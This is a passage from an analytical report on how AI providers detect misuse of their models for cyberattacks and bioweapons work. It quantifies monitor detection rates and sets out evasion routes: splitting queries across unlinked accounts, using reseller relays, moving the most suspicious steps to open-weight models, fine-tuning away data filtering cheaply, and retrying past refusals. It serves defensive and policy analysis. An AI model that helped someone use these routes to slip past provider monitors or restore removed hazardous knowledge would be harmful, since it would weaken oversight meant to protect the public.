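Attacks on computer networks can leave much less time to detect misuse. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. In another case, they used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks, which was long enough to carry out several attacks on other organisations, though it would be a short time in which to detect a laboratory project.

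### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a larger dataset to show which kinds of activity accompany more serious cyber misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

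The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation). The median account used 16 techniques. One espionage group with the maximum score used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. That group stood out because it had connected Claude to other tools that let it carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk users often look ordinary in the type and volume of techniques they use.

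These figures count techniques rather than queries, so they don't directly test whether longer use makes detection easier. But they suggest that a monitor should give some signals much more weight than others. The strongest marker of risk was lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine to others on the network. Accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The result may be partly circular, because the score includes potential impact.

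Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, showed lateral movement, so a monitor that relied only on this signal would miss most of the offenders. Lateral movement also happens late, after the intruder has entered the network, so a provider that waits for this more reliable signal loses much of the detection window. Earlier activities, such as writing malicious code, were far more common but did little to distinguish dangerous users from the rest. Legitimate security researchers may do similar preparation, but the dataset does not include them, so it cannot be used to estimate how many innocent users any of these signals would flag.

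The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more dangerous uses but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. After the analysis, Anthropic extended its classifiers to techniques associated with high scores and began developing signals for attacks that AI agents carry out over many steps. Those signals would be closer to the account-level monitoring on which the detection argument depends, but the company reports no false positive rate for them.

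### Cases that never reach a report

Providers noticed every case above, so we cannot tell from these reports what share of attackers goes undetected. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable and novel, and it says they are not typical. A rise in bans could result from more misuse, better detection or both.

The selection may also favour long use, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and someone who asked two questions would usually leave little. Even if nearly all the accounts in such a dataset had long histories, this would not show that longer use made them easier to detect. Red-team attempts like those Greenblatt proposed would be a better test, if the provider kept them secret from its investigators and compared how often the investigators detected long and short attempts.

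Providers often can't tell whether a user they detected was an attacker. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in the biology cases intended harm, and it withholds their institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. That is a good reason, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the suspicions were fair. If the influenza researcher was preparing for a natural pandemic, weeks of monitoring produced a false alarm about the person's intentions, even if the research itself was dangerous.

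Anthropic is also reporting on its own safeguards, and it competes with several of the laboratories it accuses of distillation. Its accounts are more credible because it has disclosed unflattering facts, including the eleven months without classifiers and the Yemeni group's field test. But the February risk report shows that a provider can describe its defences in detail without knowing about a large gap in them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the risk reports, has not done so, and that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI and Google have also reported attempts at distillation, so at least that form of abuse is not limited to one company.

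Anthropic links none of the cases to knowledge that filtering had removed. The scientists and weapons engineers already had expertise, and many of them had laboratories or hardware. They mostly wanted Claude to write code, analyse data and draft documents, which took a long time because there was so much to do. The cases therefore test whether providers can observe, recognise and interrupt long projects, but they are not evidence that filtering makes a project longer.

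## What identity checks and data retention add

A long derivation gives the provider more evidence of misuse only if the provider can trace the queries to one person and still has a record of them. If a monitor flags 5% of an attacker's queries, the three-flag rule catches 88% of attackers who send 100 queries from one account. If the attacker instead sends ten queries from each of ten accounts that the provider can't link, each account has only a 1.15% chance of reaching three flags, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)^10, or about 11%.

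| Unlinked accounts | Queries from each | Chance that at least one account collects three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 88% |
| 2 | 50 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | 32% |
| 10 | 10 | 11% |

Even partial linking raises the chance of detection from 11% to 71% if investigators can sort the ten accounts into two groups of five, perhaps because each group shares a payment card.

Acting on a single flag doesn't stop the attacker. The monitor would flag at least one of the ten accounts 99.4% of the time, but on average it would flag only four, and the attacker could carry on with the other six. An attacker who can easily open new accounts doesn't need to prepare them in advance. At a 5% flag rate, 100 queries produce about five flags, so a provider that bans the account at every flag would ban about five accounts. After each ban, the attacker still has the earlier answers and can continue the derivation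 from a new account.

Deleting records has a similar effect to splitting accounts. Suppose an attacker sends one query every three days, and the provider deletes everything, including the flags, after 30 days. Only ten queries are on record at any time, and the chance that three flags are ever on record together during the ten months is about 23%. If the provider deletes the text but keeps the flags, the chance returns to 88%, but a reviewer would have little text to judge the flags by.

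### What each measure contributes

Verifying identity makes second accounts harder to open, so flags from a person's separate sessions accumulate on one record. It also makes bans harder to evade and gives the police a name. Ordinary accounts often require much weaker proof of identity than a passport. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company disabled access for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. An identity check at sign-up also doesn't help when somebody steals a verified customer's access key.

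Stored logs let investigators re-examine an account when a later clue turns up, such as a link to a banned user or a flag from a new classifier. They can also reveal patterns that no single query contains. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Any one of them might look like an odd request, but a reviewer who sees them together would probably recognise the attack. Logs kept for 30 days cover a project that lasts weeks much better than one that lasts months.

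Reviewers can compare a user's queries with the user's stated purpose. If a laboratory has said it works on malaria vaccines, questions about malaria proteins need no explanation, but a long series of questions about an unrelated toxin would call for one. People can lie about their purpose, so the statement is more reliable when the provider has confirmed it with the institution.

Knowing who the researchers are also lets the provider set a different threshold for them. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 2% of the queries from 1,000 innocent researchers, and the three-flag rule singled out about 320 of them. If the provider waits for eight flags from this group, it singles out only about one. But if an attacker gets into the group and the monitor flags 5% of their queries, the chance of catching them falls from 88% to 13%. A provider that relaxes monitoring for vetted users therefore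 depends heavily on the vetting to keep attackers out.

### Retention rules and zero data retention

Since June 2026 Anthropic has stored prompts and replies for 30 days on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. The rule mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. It also applies when a business reaches the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from November 2026, extending the rule to them.

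As a temporary exception, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers, which puts another organisation between Anthropic and the user. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions an exception only for eligible members of its cybersecurity programme who already had zero data retention.

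OpenAI similarly keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval to have their content left out. It can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a customer that was itself responsible for the misuse.

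Zero data retention weakens detection most when an attacker spreads a derivation over many conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. This matters less if the model completes the derivation in one reply, because a classifier can read the reasoning chain before the provider discards it. Within one conversation, each new request normally includes the earlier messages, since the model has no other memory of them. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each step and pasting in only the previous step's result.

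A provider can keep safety flags without keeping the conversations that triggered them. Anthropic says in its customer guidance that it retains the results of its safety classifiers under zero data retention. Such a provider could still apply the three-flag rule to an account, but it could not reread the conversations or run an improved classifier over them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to monitor patterns across conversations without letting their staff read the text. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine related interactions together and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated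 monitors that analyse a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's cloud account and send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

Anthropic's design suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief using its access key. It works much less well against a front company, because the people receiving the flags would be the ones doing the hazardous work. The provider then has to rely on its real-time classifiers and on the checks it made before granting the company this arrangement. Anthropic also doesn't say whether its monitors can compare different customers' accounts, which they would have to do to catch someone working through two such accounts.

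### Reseller relays

If a reseller relay's account carries 10,000 innocent queries from many customers, a false positive rate of 0.1% per query produces about ten flags. That is enough for the three-flag rule to single out the account whether or not any customer is an attacker. An attacker's 100 queries add about five more flags, too few to stand out reliably, and the provider can't tell from the count which customer sent them. If the relay also rotates each customer among several accounts, the attacker's flags are spread across those accounts and mixed with other customers' flags.

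Identity checks don't let a provider add up one person's flags if it verifies only the reseller. A legitimate reseller could make this possible by attaching a stable code for each customer to every request, without revealing the customer's name, but an illicit reseller has strong reasons not to. Anthropic reports that illicit resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also appeared to carry requests from two other companies.

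The person behind a request may not know which model is answering. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model. These customers had no reason to give Anthropic an accurate identity or purpose.

A provider can ban an unauthorised relay without working out what each customer was doing, because the relay itself breaks the provider's rules. The evidence usually comes from payment details, network addresses and traffic volume. It doesn't depend on the length of any one customer's derivation, so filtering adds nothing to it. After a ban, the attacker may return within days through another relay.

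### Trusted access programmes

A trusted access programme combines all three measures for a small group of users. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that such programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because classifiers can't reliably identify intent. The provider therefore needs evidence about the account and the institution, and stored data it can search for misuse.

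OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and to state a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover insider risk, with measures such as periodic access reviews and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. This tier covers OpenAI's general models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription isn't enough to use its specialised biology model, which is also limited to approved users.

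Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind has similar arrangements but has published less about how it chooses members. Its *Fairwind Program* gives selected partners access to its cybersecurity models after due diligence checks. TechRepublic reported in *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) that the company had published no selection criteria for one of these models. In biology, Google DeepMind (2026) says it is granting trusted researchers access to its latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Its safety framework treats this kind of access as a "low-risk" restricted release, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

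Identity checks alone would not have resolved Anthropic's own cases. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported research, and a passport check would have confirmed who they were. Their projects might also have matched their institutions' stated missions. To exclude them, a programme has to decide which institutions and lines of research it trusts, and a government laboratory that conceals its real aims can supply genuine documents for all its staff. These programmes are probably much better at keeping out lone attackers and small groups, who have no respectable institution to vouch for them. Such people are also the most likely to need a model to supply knowledge they lack.

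### Costs and replies

Many businesses have duties of confidentiality that make it hard to let an AI company store their data, and they resisted Anthropic's June retention rule within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 19, 2026, that it expected to serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data. This gave Anthropic a commercial reason to reconsider, and about two weeks later it announced its customer-controlled system. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. The June rule still applies to subscribers outside that group, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

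Competition evidently can weaken a safeguard that one provider adopts alone. In this case it also pushed both companies towards designs that keep some monitoring across conversations, so a provider can protect privacy to some degree and still monitor accounts. Under these designs, however, a person at the provider no longer reads the evidence. Mistakes may be harder to correct as a result, because a customer who wants to appeal under OpenAI's system may have to hand over the text that the system was meant to protect.

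People still have to review the flags, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that under Anthropic's new system the customer's security staff do this. They know their colleagues' jobs, so they can clear many false alarms quickly, but they may know little about biological weapons. They may also be reluctant to report their own employer's research.

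Much of the harm from mistakes falls on scientists. Linking accounts makes a mistaken ban last as long as a correct one, and a mistaken referral could bring the police to an innocent person's laboratory. Restrictions also affect people who are not under suspicion. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which excludes independent researchers and probably many small laboratories. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5 passes dual-use biology requests to the weaker Opus 5, so it was not yet usable for professional research. Attackers, and researchers who find the restrictions intolerable, can move to a competitor with fewer checks, as the platform in the chikungunya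 case did with its sensitive requests.

One reply is to require the checks only at a separate endpoint, as in Greenblatt's scheme, so that most customers avoid them. This also reduces false alarms on the general model. In the example with 1,000 researchers among 100,000 users, the three-flag rule wrongly singled out about 330 people. If a specialist needs five minutes to read each of their 100 queries, reviewing all of them takes 2,750 hours. Once the researchers move to their own endpoint, the rule wrongly singles out only about eight people on the general model, and reviewing their queries takes less than 70 hours. A long series of biology questions on the general model also becomes more suspicious, because most people with a professional reason to ask them would be using the separate endpoint.

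The gain is smaller if the general model still has the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers can therefore ask for whatever the model remembers, perhaps in a single query, and the account may never accumulate three flags. If the provider had filtered the dangerous knowledge out of the general model as well, the attacker would still have to derive the answer, and each further query would add to the record of an identified account.

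## Open-weight models, where nobody observes the attempts

Identity checks, stored logs and monitors are no use against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. A longer derivation takes that person more computing time, but it gives the provider no further chance to catch them.

### A race between success and capture

Suppose an attacker makes repeated attempts at a hazardous derivation on a hosted model. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the provider catches the attacker during it with probability c, whether or not it would have succeeded. If both happen in the same attempt, the provider withholds the answer and the attacker loses. An attempt therefore succeeds undetected with probability s(1 − c). With probability (1 − s)(1 − c) it fails undetected, and the attacker starts again with the same prospects. The chance P of succeeding before capture satisfies

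P = s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − c)P, so P = s(1 − c) / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)).

With s = 2% and c = 5%, P is about 28%. If filtering halves s to 1%, P falls to about 16%.

On an open-weight model, c is zero and the formula gives P = 1 for any s above zero, so an attacker who can keep trying eventually succeeds. If s is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100 = 87%. If filtering halves s, the attacker needs about 200 attempts for the same chance.

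The formula is simpler in terms of odds, since P/(1 − P) = s(1 − c)/c. Halving s always halves the attacker's odds, but how much this lowers P depends on the monitor.

| Chance of capture per attempt | Success before capture, s = 2% | Success before capture, s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (unlimited attempts) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 91% |
| 1.4% | 59% | 41% |
| 5% | 28% | 16% |
| 20% | 7% | 4% |

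Filtering makes the largest difference, about 17 percentage points, when c is near 1.4%. This fits the earlier suggestion that filtering helps most when monitoring is mediocre.

Filtering can also change c. If it halves s and lengthens each attempt from one query to two, each with a 5% chance of capture, c rises to 9.75% and P falls from 28% to 8.5%. But if c halves along with s, P stays at 28%.

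The hosted figures assume that an attacker who is caught cannot start again. An attacker who can return under a new identity four times has five races, and succeeds in at least one of them 80% of the time at s = 2% and 58% of the time at s = 1%. Without effective identity checks, a hosted model becomes more like an open-weight one, because the attacker can keep trying after being caught.

The open-weight figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But a model may be unable to reach some answers at all. Suppose there is an even chance that it reaches the answer in 4% of attempts or never does. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is now only 49%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Filtering can protect an open-weight model by putting answers out of reach in this way. For facts that come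 only from measurement, s is zero, and repetition is useless unless the attacker supplies those facts from another source.

The attacker must also recognise a right answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a piece of code, but a plausible answer in biology may need a laboratory test. If filtering lowers the success rate s from 2% to 1%, 200 attempts produce about two right answers and 198 wrong ones. An attacker who can tell them apart only by testing, and can run only ten tests, has about a 10% chance of finding a right one, compared with 18% without filtering. Filtering then nearly halves the risk even though nobody is watching the model, because a smaller share of the answers are right. The claim that filtering barely slows someone with open weights is therefore strongest for computer attacks and weaker for biology.

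### What a long derivation costs in hardware

The hardware bill for a derivation is

cost = tokens needed ÷ tokens per hour × price per hour.

We have no measurements of how many tokens an attempt takes, so we assume 100,000, about the length of a novel. Two hundred attempts would then take 20 million tokens.

In NVIDIA's benchmarks, the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generates 1,253 tokens per second per GPU on a machine with eight H200 GPUs, the processors that run such models, when the machine processes requests in bulk. That is 4.5 million tokens an hour per GPU, so 20 million tokens take 4.4 GPU-hours, or 33 minutes on the whole machine. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price of renting an H200 in November 2026 at $4.61 an hour, so generating 20 million tokens costs about $20.

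At s = 2%, the attacker would have needed only 100 attempts, costing about $10, so filtering that halves the success rate adds about $10 to the attacker's cost. If filtering cut the rate a hundredfold, to 0.02%, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts and a billion tokens, which would still cost only about $1,000.

These figures are rough. Sarı found H200 listings from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, so the bill could be between $9 and $61. Benchmark results also come from carefully tuned systems, and the organisation behind this benchmark did not verify the H200 figure. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates* reports about 5,600 tokens per second for a different open model, GLM-4.6, on eight H200s, which is a little over half NVIDIA's rate. At that speed, the 20 million tokens would cost $37.

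For a newer model, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* estimates $0.30 per million tokens. That price covers both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, and the test requests had eight times as many read tokens as written ones. Even if the written tokens accounted for the entire cost, they would cost $2.70 per million, or $54 for the whole job.

Newer chips cost more per hour but less per token. NVIDIA's GB300 system generates 5,842 tokens per second per GPU on the same test, more than four times the H200's rate, while Sarı's median price for the related B300 is only about twice as high. That would reduce the cost to about $9. By April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, a system of 288 such GPUs reached up to 2.5 million tokens per second, or about 8,700 per GPU.

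All these rates depend on running many requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* distinguishes the speed at which one user receives text from the total a GPU produces for all users, and the total largely determines the cost per token. Two hundred independent attempts can run side by side, but the steps of a single derivation can't if each depends on the previous one. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of 20 million tokens would take 111 hours, and renting eight H200s for that long would cost about $4,100. This might deter someone who is merely curious, but probably not a group that is also paying for a laboratory.

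GPU shortages may be a greater obstacle than price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists short-term rentals of the H100, an older chip, as sold out from February to April 2026. In November, Sarı could confirm that only 30% of H100 listings were available. If a smaller model will do, attackers who own a consumer GPU can avoid the rental market and leave no payment record with a cloud company. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer GPUs in August 2025 were matching the best performance of a year or less before.

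A real task can cost much more than the $20 in the example. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. This is one of the few examples of something like a hazardous derivation with a known price, since the model had to work out from each fix how to exploit the flaw. No filter was involved, so the example doesn't show how much a filter would add to the price.

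### Putting the missing knowledge back

An attacker with the weights may not need to derive anything, because they can fine-tune the model (train it further) on the material the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models, which had scored about as well as guessing on the harder biothreat questions. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Attackers can consistently undo those safeguards within several hundred steps.

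The resistance is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it is cheap to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calculates that one such fine-tuning run takes close to ten hours on a single H200, or about $50 at $5 an hour, and puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. The filtering itself took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is nearly 300 times the GPU-hours an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, though on a different type of chip.

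*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also reports the most detailed measurements of how this cost changes with model size. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each model could predict hidden parts of a sequence, the effects of mutations, and which parts far apart in the sequence touch when the protein folds.

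Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and largely preserved their performance on others. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, recovering the ability to predict hidden parts of viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations took less than 7 hours.

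At the same price per unit of computation, the model with 650 million parameters would cost about $15 to restore, and the one with 150 million between $1 and $1.50. The larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they had so much more to regain that they still cost more to restore. A twentyfold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the cost by a factor of between 32 and 83.

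If that trend held for another hundredfold increase, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This is a very long extrapolation from a few protein models. In Rathi and Radford's text models, the share of training data needed for recovery changed with size differently than in the protein models, so the trend may not carry over to chatbots. Still, the evidence doesn't show that $80 is enough to restore the largest open models, and the paper acknowledges that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

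The price also leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but a suitable collection of text on another dangerous subject may not exist. Some attackers also lack the skill to fine-tune a model. In the protein experiments, the models relied on data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family and did not readily generalise from other families. The researchers find this encouraging for proposals to control access to the most dangerous data.

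Fine-tuning on data that a filter permits can restore some of the predictive ability that filtering removed. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model more, so the filtered model remained behind. All these tests measure prediction, and the researchers don't claim that recovering a score restores the ability to cause harm. They also didn't look for attacks that require fewer resources than full fine-tuning, though they think such attacks may exist.

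On the figures above, fine-tuning can cost more than a single derivation, about $50 compared with $20, although the two estimates come from models of very different sizes. But the attacker pays for fine-tuning only once, after which the model can recall the restored knowledge whenever someone asks, and the altered copy can be shared. Fine-tuning can also supply measured facts that reasoning alone can't reach. The main drawback is that the attacker must already have the documents, and could instead read them or paste them into a prompt. The restored model mainly helps a person who can obtain the material but can't understand or apply it unaided.

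### When attackers can choose an unmonitored model

An attacker may be better off with an open model even if it is much worse than a hosted one. The hosted model with s = 2% and c = 5% gave a 28% chance of success. An open model with a tenth of the success rate, 0.2% per attempt, reaches the same 28% after about 160 attempts, which would cost about $16 in hardware. After about 1,000 attempts and $100, the chance reaches 87%. Monitoring a hosted model therefore protects mainly against tasks that open models can't complete in any number of attempts an attacker could afford.

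An attacker can also divide the work between a hosted model and an open one. In the earlier example, the three-flag rule caught 88% of attackers who sent 100 queries to a hosted model. If the attacker runs 60 of those queries on an open model, the chance of detection falls to 32%. If those 60 were the most suspicious ones, and the monitor flags each of the remaining 40 only 1% of the time, the chance of detection falls below 1%. Filtering the hosted model does not prevent this if an open model still has the knowledge that was filtered out.

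How much protection remains depends on how far open models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In this estimate, an open model counts as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

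*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models on computer attacks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, it matched one released almost seven months before. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different index of cyber capability. None of these figures concerns biology, and because the two organisations used different tests, they don't show whether the lag has started to grow again.

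The prices and safeguards of open-weight models give attackers little reason to stay with a hosted model. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

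There is less evidence that misusers actually switch to open-weight models. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case sent sensitive requests to more permissive models, but Anthropic's account does not establish that these were open-weight models running unobserved. The influenza researcher stayed with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 scores 143 on Epoch AI's index, whereas Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download from January 2026, scores 148. The researcher may not have thought of the work as misuse, may have found Claude more convenient, or may have preferred it for biology, which the index does not measure separately. Some users therefore remain under observation when a stronger unmonitored model is available, though attackers who know they have something to hide are presumably more likely to switch.

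### The value of a delay

The strongest reason to monitor hosted models anyway is that the newest capabilities usually appear there first. If the lag stays at six months, monitors always cover the latest six months of progress, but each capability becomes available without monitoring six months after it first appears. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best hosted systems before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

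Six months can be enough to find and repair many software flaws. Software companies could use the time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which the attacks in the Firefox result exploited. The same delay is probably less useful in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. It could still help if governments used it to improve screening or disease surveillance, or if it held back an attacker until such measures were in place.

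The lag in months may also understate the protection. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A short lag can also mean a wide gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used another general index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

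The gap between open and closed models matters most if only the most capable models can complete a dangerous derivation. A user can compensate for an open model's tenfold lower success rate by making more attempts, but more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. As long as they don't, anyone who needs that level of capability has to use a model whose provider can monitor the attempts.

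The delay ends permanently when a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards can fix it the same day, but people who have downloaded an open model keep their copies. Any method of restoring the model's missing knowledge continues to work on those copies, so the developer's last chance to test for such methods is before release.

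People still disagree about whether to release such models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk applied to certain closed models but, as of August 2026, reportedly did not cover open ones.
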